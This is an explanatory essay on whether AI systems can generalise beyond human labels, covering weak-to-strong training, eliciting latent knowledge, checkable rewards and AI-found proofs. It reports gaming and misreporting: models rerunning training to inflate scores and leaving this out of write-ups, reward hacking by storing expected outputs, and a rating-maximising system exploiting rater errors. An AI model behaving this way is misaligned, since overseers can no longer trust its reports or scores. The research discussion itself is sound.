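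Errors like these cancel out because they are unrelated to what is in the picture, but systematic errors don't. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, that preference is a pattern in the labels like any other, and more labels from the same raters only make it clearer.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of error at equal accuracy in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained simple "student" classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. In one test, the labels came from a classifier that used only part of this representation, so a student with all of it could copy every mistake. That student became hardly more accurate than its labels. In the other test, they randomly flipped correct labels until the error rate was the same, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

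Yudkowsky bases an argument against human feedback on systematic error. It appears in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He writes that people who rate answers make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best way to predict their ratings includes predicting their errors. A system that learned the ratings perfectly and then maximised them would seek out the cases where people give high marks by mistake. Yudkowsky expects that a powerful enough system of this kind would kill its operators.

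The theorem does not support the argument that, because networks tolerate enormous numbers of wrong labels, biased ratings should reduce accuracy only slightly. It covers errors spread evenly across the wrong answers, while Yudkowsky has in mind cases where most raters make the same mistake. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks also coped when the errors favoured easily confused classes, so the errors need not be perfectly even. But that is still very different from nearly every rater getting the same kind of case wrong.

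A better reply is that no real system learns ratings perfectly. Training uses limited data, starts from a pretrained model and stops early, so experiments are needed to find out whether a network learns its raters' errors. This seems right, but it largely fails to address the second half of Yudkowsky's argument, which is about maximising. A reward model that is wrong about 2% of cases is 98% accurate as long as the cases aren't selected for their scores. A policy trained to score highly can learn to produce cases from that 2%, which is how over-optimisation happens.

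### Being true and looking true

A system can learn the wrong rule even when its raters made no mistakes in training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. A planning program uses these predictions to find actions that lead to good-looking pictures. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look good whatever is really happening. To predict those pictures correctly, the model may well need to represent the tampering internally. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train the model to report such facts.

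The obvious method is to ask the model questions and train it on people's answers. But two rules fit those answers, saying what is true and saying what a person who saw the pictures would believe. The rules agree whenever the pictures are not misleading, so those cases do not determine which rule the model learns, a problem called underspecification. If the pictures misled the raters a few times in training, the labels fit the second rule better. For example, if 50 of 10,000 labels are wrong for this reason, "what a person would believe" matches all 10,000 and "what is true" matches only 9,950. A model that learns to predict the person's answer is called a human simulator. Developers can correct the labels in misleading cases they know about, but not in cases where the pictures mislead them too.

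Lang and Forré suggest interpreting each label in the light of what the rater believed. In OpenAI's experiment with the robot hand, people approved when the hand was merely between the ball and the camera. If developers know that a rater thought the robot had grasped the ball, they can count the approval in favour of grasping. Lang and Forré assume that a rating is a sum over features of the behaviour:

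rating = sum of (how strongly the rater believes the feature is present) × (how much the rater values it).

Developers who know the beliefs and the ratings can then solve for the values, as with simultaneous equations, if the examples vary enough. Suppose a rater believes that every robot that grasped the ball also left the table tidy, and gives each one 10 points. The value of grasping the ball and the value of a tidy table add up to 10, but they could be 10 and 0 or 3 and 7, so developers can't tell from these ratings how good it is to grasp the ball but leave a mess.

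A harder problem is that nobody has a list of the features people use to judge something. Lang and Forré prove that, under certain conditions, a different list can replace it if a linear formula translates one into the other. They propose building such a list from the internal activity of a large language model, but have not tried it.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Experiments on unreliable labels need a labeller that gets some cases wrong and a way to know the right answers. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model takes the place of the human and labels examples for a more capable one, on tasks where the researchers already have correct labels.

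Burns and colleagues did this with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The result is

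share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy. In a side experiment with photographs, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 42%. A student that merely copied its teacher would recover nothing.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts:

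| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

The last row is reward modelling, with the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT. This task is closest to how developers use human judgements, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues do not know why. When the student was far more capable than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once, apparently because it had begun to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 percentage points to the share recovered,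 but finding the peak requires correct labels.

Some changes to the training helped a great deal. On the language questions, Burns and colleagues mixed the teacher's label with the student's own opinion:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer (1 for yes, 0 for no).

If α is 0.75, the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student predicts "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%. Training therefore reinforces the student's own prediction when it disagrees with the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results worse on some datasets, as one would expect where the student's prediction is wrong and the teacher's is right.

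Training in stages, with each model teaching a somewhat larger one, helped in chess but did not improve reward modelling in preliminary tests. Reward modelling improved by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student was first trained on the text of the conversations, without information about which answers people preferred.

### Training only on the easy cases

The other option is to leave out the cases people cannot judge. The linked-equations experiment by Ran-Milo and colleagues gave an encouraging result: a model trained on a mixture of easier problems did better on hard problems than one trained on hard problems. But training on only very easy problems failed.

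Two studies from 2024 were also encouraging. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on easy problems would not necessarily solve harder ones, but that a reward model trained the same way could still be useful on them. If so, people could label the problems they understand and use the resulting reward model to score answers to harder ones.

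Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, think such results overstate the case. They took thousands of language models' results on six standard test sets and fitted a formula from educational testing to all of them at once, which gave each question a difficulty score. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, comparing a model's ability with a question's difficulty. They then divided each test set into ten equal bands by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on a single band, and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

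Fine-tuning on one difficulty band produced the largest gains in neighbouring bands, and the gains shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. When the gap was large enough, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the same model before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest band improved on nearby bands but did badly from the middle of the range upwards. On a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bands made models worse at easy questions. School arithmetic was a partial exception, where the Qwen models generalised moderately well but the Llama models did not.

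This is fairly good evidence for step 3 of the extrapolation argument, because the measure of distance did not depend on the result and the trend was similar for all seven models. The drops below the baseline are weaker evidence. One test set had only 756 questions, or about 76 per band, and fine-tuning a finished chatbot on so few examples can itself make it worse.

Kordi and colleagues also measured difficulty using scores from models, whereas the earlier studies relied wholly or partly on human judgements, such as the school year a question is meant for. The two measures hardly match. A group of questions that people call hard therefore includes many that models find easy, which may have inflated the earlier results. But human difficulty is the relevant measure when the aim is to go beyond what people can label. If many questions that are hard for people are easy for models, easy-to-hard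 training is more promising, and Kordi and colleagues' results do not contradict that. They also did not test reward models, where Sun and colleagues had their best results.

Chess puzzles on the website Lichess have difficulty ratings based on how human players do on them. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easy puzzles, with rating cut-offs between 800 and 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher, but on puzzles rated above 2,000 they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

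### Weak labels and unfamiliar data together

In the weak-to-strong experiments so far, the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test data all came from the same distribution. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the teacher labelled data unlike its training data, as when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. The teacher, an old image classifier trained on clean photographs, labelled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its teacher.

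Results were similar under three more realistic shifts. With wildlife cameras in new places, tumour slides from a new hospital and satellite images from other years, students recovered less than 2% of the gap on average, compared with about 61% on ordinary photographs. With text, by contrast, when teachers trained on judgements of helpfulness had to judge harmlessness, students still recovered about 22% of the gap, against 23% with no shift, though they had three times as many examples to learn from.

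Jeon and colleagues found that having several teachers helps. The student starts with the examples they all agree on, then learns how much weight to give each teacher. In most runs it gave the most weight to the best teacher, without seeing any correct labels. With three teachers, the average share recovered on the realistic image shifts rose to 16%. These teachers differed only in the random numbers used in training. Experts who all learned the same mistake would agree about it, so the method would treat their mistake as an easy example.

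In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and student models with 8 billion on one set of human preferences, then tested both on other sets that were also about helpfulness or harmlessness. They conclude that success on familiar data often hides a failure to transfer. In one case, a student beat its teacher by 3.1 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on but only matched it on another.

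Their figures support weak-to-strong training more than that conclusion suggests. Students trained in the ordinary way beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets and in 9 of 12 on familiar ones. Compared with a large model trained on correct labels, students scored on average 1.0 point lower on familiar data and 6.4 points lower on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels. The remaining 5.2 would have been lost even if every label in the original dataset had been correct, so most of the loss came from changing the dataset. Some of it may not be error, since the people who labelled the datasets followed different instructions and may have wanted different things.

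As a remedy, Le and colleagues tried penalising the student when its internal activity moved away from that of the pretrained model. For one pair of datasets, this raised the student's lead over its teacher from 0.6 to 4.4 points. Across all the unfamiliar tests, however, it narrowed the gap to the ceiling only from 6.4 to 5.5 points. With the penalty, the student also fell 2.6 points behind its teacher in one test where the two had been tied.

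### Teaching an ability or selecting one

A student model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from, which Burns and colleagues explain by what the model learned before it saw the labels. A model trained on a large part of the internet may already represent whether an answer is correct, in which case the labels only need to indicate that the developers want correct answers.

Selecting a rule that a model has already learned takes far less information than teaching it a new one. Suppose pretraining has left a model with 1,000 rules, one of them correct, and any two disagree on half of all questions. The chance that at least one wrong rule fits correct labels on 20 random questions is then at most 999 / 2²⁰, or about one in a thousand. Random errors in some of the labels would only increase the number needed.

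Several results fit this account. Showing the largest models five examples in the prompt, with no training, often worked about as well as fine-tuning them. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. On some language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the teacher's flawed labels made the right answer easier to read from the student's internal activity. A simple classifier reading that activity was 72% accurate before the fine-tuning and 78% after, while full training on correct labels gave 82%.

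But labels can also make a model worse, which selection alone would not do. Some chess students with very weak teachers played worse than they had before fine-tuning, and some of the models that Kordi and colleagues trained on a single band also did worse than before fine-tuning. It is also unclear why selection would work for language questions but mostly fail for reward modelling. Perhaps pretraining gives a model a clear notion of which answer is correct but a much vaguer notion of which answer a particular group of raters would prefer.

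If the account is even partly right, step 1 of the extrapolation argument is too strong, because both the labels and the pretraining text are evidence about right answers, even though people wrote most of that text. The account also implies that labels can select only from what the model learned in pretraining, which probably includes "what a person would say". In the example with 1,000 rules, no number of labels from the same people would rule that out.

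### What a stand-in leaves out

Burns and colleagues point out that their students may have been unusually bad at copying their teachers. Pretraining had not taught GPT-4 to predict the mistakes of a much smaller model, whereas models trained on human writing get a lot of practice at predicting people. To test how much this matters, they added the teacher's answer to every question, which made copying trivial. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. When training also reinforced the student's own answers, the share fell from about 80% to under 5%. The test is extreme, but this poor result bears directly on the human simulator.

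The experiments also used tasks that people can do. The pretraining text probably contained science questions much like those in the tests, with answers by people who understood them. For a task beyond any human expert, there may be no such text, and the ability might be harder to bring out. The photograph experiment partly addresses this concern, because its student was pretrained only on unlabelled images and still recovered 42% of the gap. But people can easily recognise objects in photographs, so the result is little evidence about tasks they find hard.

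Burns and colleagues also measured the reward model's accuracy without ever training a policy against it. Le and colleagues optimised only by picking the best of four answers. A reward model that does well in these experiments could still have errors that stronger optimisation would expose.

Measuring the share of the gap recovered requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to test the student. Burns and colleagues also consulted correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. On a task that nobody can judge and no program can check, developers could not tell a student that had recovered 80% of the gap from one that had recovered none.

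## Whether automatically checked rewards remove the dependence on human labels

Training on automatically checked rewards is the most direct challenge to step 1 of the extrapolation argument, that a learner's only evidence about right answers is human labels or models of those labels. Such rewards can come from the rules of a game, tests run on code, or a program that checks each line of a formal proof.

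### Self-play in Go

The best-known early success is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). It started with random moves and knew only the rules. For any position, its network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search used both to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network alone. The program played games against itself this way, and the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's moves and the winner of each game, which made the next round of searches stronger.

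After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues trained a similar network on human experts' games, and it predicted experts' moves better but played Go worse. Human labels are therefore not the only possible evidence about good moves.

Self-play removes the human labels, but the system still has a training distribution. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a later, superhuman self-play program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into unusual positions, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. The rules still determine the correct score in such positions, but KataGo had probably trained on too few of them. So step 3, that errors grow with distance, might hold even where step 1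 fails, if we measure distance from the cases a system has trained on.

### How checkable rewards train a language model

Developers now train language models with automatically checked rewards, mainly in mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The model writes several answers to a problem (eight in some of the paper's experiments), and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely.

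A common version, called GRPO, weights each answer by

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has a weight of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries will produce a mixed group of eight 57% of the time, but one that solves it once in a thousand tries will do so less than 1% of the time. A model therefore learns very little from problems far beyond its ability. Similarly, Ran-Milo and colleagues' model learned almost nothing when trained only on long chains.

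How much human labelling remains in this procedure depends on the checker. In mathematics, the program usually compares the model's final answer with a known one. If a person worked out that answer, it is a human label, but the model can still find its own reasoning. Unit tests contain a programmer's decisions about what the code should do with certain inputs. To check a model's proof, a proof checker needs only the statement being proved, so it can reward a proof of a statement that no one has proved before.

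In each case people still choose the problems and write the rules, and a language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing. But automatic checks can reward answers that no person has seen, so step 1 is false as a general claim about learning. The remaining question is how far a model trained on such rewards can go beyond the human writing.

### Whether the training adds ability

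Yue and colleagues argue that it mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of tries has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128.

Allowing more tries per problem can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on each try, while another has a 90% chance on 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one try per problem, the first model scores 2% and the second 63%. If a problem counts as solved when any try succeeds, their scores are equal at about 60 tries, and at 256 tries the first scores 99% while the second is still at 70%.

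Yue and colleagues repeatedly found this kind of reversal when they compared models before and after training on checkable rewards. For the mathematics tests, they used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. During one training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell.

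To check whether the original models were just guessing, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school arithmetic problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of tries. The original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was valid. The results were also similar in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing.

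The trained models mostly gave answers that the original models would have been fairly likely to write. By contrast, training a small model on reasoning written by a stronger one raised its score however many tries it was allowed. The small model could therefore learn to solve more problems, but reinforcement learning had not led it to those solutions.

These training runs were fairly short, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer ones would change the result. A month later, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training could change it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points, and on some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original failed however many tries it had. The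 gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, pass@k at high k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

Neither team could say exactly what its models had learned before the reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, therefore trained their own 100-million-parameter models from scratch. They pretrained them on computer-generated word problems, such as ones about animals in a zoo, that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then trained them with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

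On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the model's first-try accuracy but never its pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any it had trained on. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. These gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or too hard.

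This explains much of the disagreement. Standard mathematics and programming tests resemble a lot of pretraining text, so Yue and colleagues mostly tested models on problems like the familiar ones in this experiment. ProRL's puzzles were probably closer to the unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on problems that a model fails on the first try but solves within many tries, and choosing new ones as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its starting ability.

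Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on pretraining data. Pretraining included long problems in one setting, but only two-operation problems, if any, in a second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The model failed to learn long problems in the second setting when that setting had made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, but learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations when it had made up 1%. One per cent was still a lot of data, about 100 million tokens.

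Ability is also hard to separate from reliability on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 tries, so even with 128 tries its chance of success is only 0.3%. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it will succeed in 37% of single tries. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now complete a proof that it almost never completed before. Yue and colleagues note that typing at random would produce a correct solution given enough tries, so a tiny chance of success should not count as an existing ability.

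### Mathematical results that nobody had confirmed

In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical questions whose answers no person knew. This is strong evidence that learning that starts from human data can reach correct answers that humans had not already confirmed.

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Arranging the points in a suitable square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. If we write the number of pairs as n raised to some power, the power for the grid falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the same must happen for every arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved this by constructing arrangements for which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the power can be at least 1.014.

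Most experts had believed Erdős's conjecture, so a model that had only learned to predict what experts think would probably have tried to prove it. OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. People were still closely involved. OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. A group of outside mathematicians also checked it.

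The construction uses tools from algebraic number theory that specialists already knew, but nobody had expected them to matter for this question. Jacob Tsimerman, an outside mathematician, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can explore difficult territory for longer than people without being overwhelmed. Several experts thought that a proof of the conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample, because it would probably have required entirely new ideas. On their account, the model combined familiar tools in an unfamiliar way, and the extrapolation argument gives us little reason to expect that kind of generalisation.

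The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take a list of numbers to another list of the same length by means of polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible near every point, and the conjecture was that the whole map must then be reversible too. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credited the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It takes (x, y, z) to these three numbers, which Baez (2026) posted the same day:

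- y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³
- 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y
- 2x − x³z − 3x²y

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map cannot be reversed. Anyone can check these values by hand. At the second point, for example, xy is −3/2 and the first expression comes to 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. The example shows that people can easily confirm an answer once they have it, even when it is far from anything they had confirmed before.

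The largest result was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was therefore a joint achievement, whereas OpenAI's model found the unit distance proof on its own.

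In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library explain why they are fully confident in the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the library's statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People still had to judge whether the library's short statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis, but not whether the proof's 17 million lines were correct.

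They also did not yet understand most of those lines. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein (2026) posted the second draft of a guide to the proof, listed on the page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The 265-page draft still relied on 13 assumptions that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians knew that the proof was correct well before they could follow it.

### What a check on the final answer can show

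A checker can be used to train a model, guide a search or verify a finished answer. The mathematics program AlphaProof used one in training, where each accepted proof changed the model. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used one to guide a search. Language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks the steps, and the agent solved nine open Erdős problems this way. In the Riemann case, the published checks came at the end, so they show that the answer is right but not what kind of training enabled the system to find it. Likewise, OpenAI's announcement gives no details of the rewards behind its unit distance proof. These successes show that such systems can get beyond human answers, but they are weaker evidence that checkable rewards were the cause.

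They are also weak evidence about error rates, which are the subject of step 3. Suppose a system finds a correct proof of an open problem once in 1,000 tries. With 5,000 tries it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker will discard the failures. The system's error rate is 99.9%, but its users see only a correct proof. Without the checker, they would have to find it among almost 5,000 wrong ones.

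### Tasks where a score is slow or easy to inflate

Researchers can check a new machine learning method by training a model with it and measuring the result, but each test takes many hours of computing, and results vary by chance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a useful training method. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

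Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full report by Owen (2026), which is too little to count as an improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score more likely by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. The score was misleading even though a program computed it, so researchers had to check everything by hand.

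This is one task and one human method, which Epoch AI chose after the method had succeeded. Most human researchers given the same 3,000 hours might not have matched it either. Newer models that already knew about the method failed to match it fully, so some of the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea rather than thinking of it. The company Prime Intellect reached a similar conclusion in its own tests of research agents, where the winning methods all resembled existing ones.

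Agents did much better where established tests defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. Each training run took about half an hour, and public tests scored the result. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not used, so they were not just tricks for raising a particular score. Eight hours is short for research, but the contrast with Epoch AI's result suggests that fast and reliable checks matter a great deal.

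A flawed checker can do more harm in training than in a final test, because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 1% of its tries, and in another 2% writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem, perhaps by storing the expected outputs. Both earn the same reward, so at first two-thirds of the rewards reinforce the trick. This resembles the over-optimisation of reward models, except that the model exploits gaps in the tests rather than a network's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers. Their program had the correct steps because it had generated the problems, but for real problems somebody would have to supply or judge them.

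Better models still behave this way. GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on a test of computer work in June 2026, but OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

### Transfer to tasks without a checker

Many important tasks, such as advising a patient or judging a policy, have no automatic check. If training on mathematics and code also improved performance on these tasks, checkable rewards could reduce the need for human labels much more widely. There is little direct evidence on whether this improvement occurs.

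The closest evidence comes from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025), which examined whether gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects. In most of the 20 or so reasoning models it covered, the gains did not transfer. In a controlled comparison, however, a model trained only on mathematics with reinforcement learning also did well in other subjects, while one trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. This is encouraging, but tests of science questions, coding and planning mostly have definite answers too, so the result does not show transfer to tasks where nobody can readily tell a good answer from a bad one.

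The unit distance proof is also suggestive, because a general-purpose model produced it and experts had to read it. But experts agree much more about what makes a proof valid than about what makes a policy wise.

Transfer to tasks without a checker may also be imperfect, because "solve the problem" and "satisfy the checker" earn the same reward whenever the checker is right, just as "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" did in CoinRun. A model that had learned to satisfy the checker might, on a task without one, try to satisfy whoever reads its answer. The reruns in Epoch AI's test look more like attempts to satisfy the checker than to solve the problem, though Owen and Bye could not tell whether they reflected deliberate cheating or confusion.

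A direct test would train only one of two copies of a model on checkable tasks. Experts would judge both copies' work on tasks that no program can score, without knowing which copy produced which work. They would need enough time to find mistakes that look correct, so the test would be slow and expensive, and it would still depend on human judgement.

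## Whether pattern recognition can amount to general learning

Steps 4 and 5 of the extrapolation argument are about learning in general, a phrase people use for at least five different abilities. For example, a program trained to find tumours in one hospital's scans generalises within its training distribution if it reads new scans from that hospital correctly, and outside it if it also reads scans from another hospital's machines correctly. It has many skills if it can also draft letters and answer questions about drugs. It acquires skills efficiently if it can learn to read a new kind of scan from 20 examples when other programs need 20,000. It continues to learn after training if it uses this month's mistakes to perform better next month.

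A system can have some of these abilities without the others. AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman skill at Go, but it needed millions of games and could play nothing else. A chatbot with fixed parameters has many skills but may keep nothing from yesterday's conversations. Much of the disagreement about step 5 is between people who have different abilities in mind.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

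In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a program's skill by writing their own knowledge into it, as the makers of chess computers did, or by adding training data. His example is a table that stores past situations with a suitable action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough recorded play, such a table could master any video game, but it would still fail in situations unlike any it had stored.

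He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. Without its various weights, his formula is the average over those tasks of

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task requires beyond what the training examples determine. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, each starting with 10 units of prior knowledge, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90, the first is five times as intelligent on Chollet's measure. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them through the lengths of shortest programs, so in practice the definition is mainly a guide to designing tests.

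Chollet also distinguished degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalise, since nothing in the game is new to it. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought only people, and possibly some animals, could do this.

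On this view, a trained network with fixed parameters is a product of intelligence, like a proof written on paper, and the intelligence was in the process that produced it. This is the clearest version of the claim that no number of fixed skills amounts to general intelligence. But it supports step 5 only for systems that stop adapting when training ends.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. For example, someone who took 30 years to understand a subject better than anybody else would score badly on Chollet's formula.

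### Outliers, experience and explanations

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail on outliers, meaning cases unlike those in training. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes a small network that learned to copy binary numbers from examples that all ended in 0. It then copied 1111 as 1110, because each output unit learns its own connections and the last unit had only been trained to output 0. People who see the same examples usually infer that the rule is to copy the number. Marcus concluded that a general learner needs symbols and variables, so that a rule such as "output = input" applies to any value. Xu and colleagues' networks failed in a similar way when one input never varied in training.

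Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, accepts that networks generalise but thinks they do it much worse than people. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and says that today's models resemble the first.

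Children also learn language from far fewer words than language models do. By age 13, a child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words, according to an estimate by Warstadt and colleagues (2023), while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is at least 100,000 times as much text. Evolution may have prepared children to learn language, and they also learn from seeing and touching things. But Sutskever points out that evolution had no time to prepare us for mathematics or programming, and people still learn these from little data.

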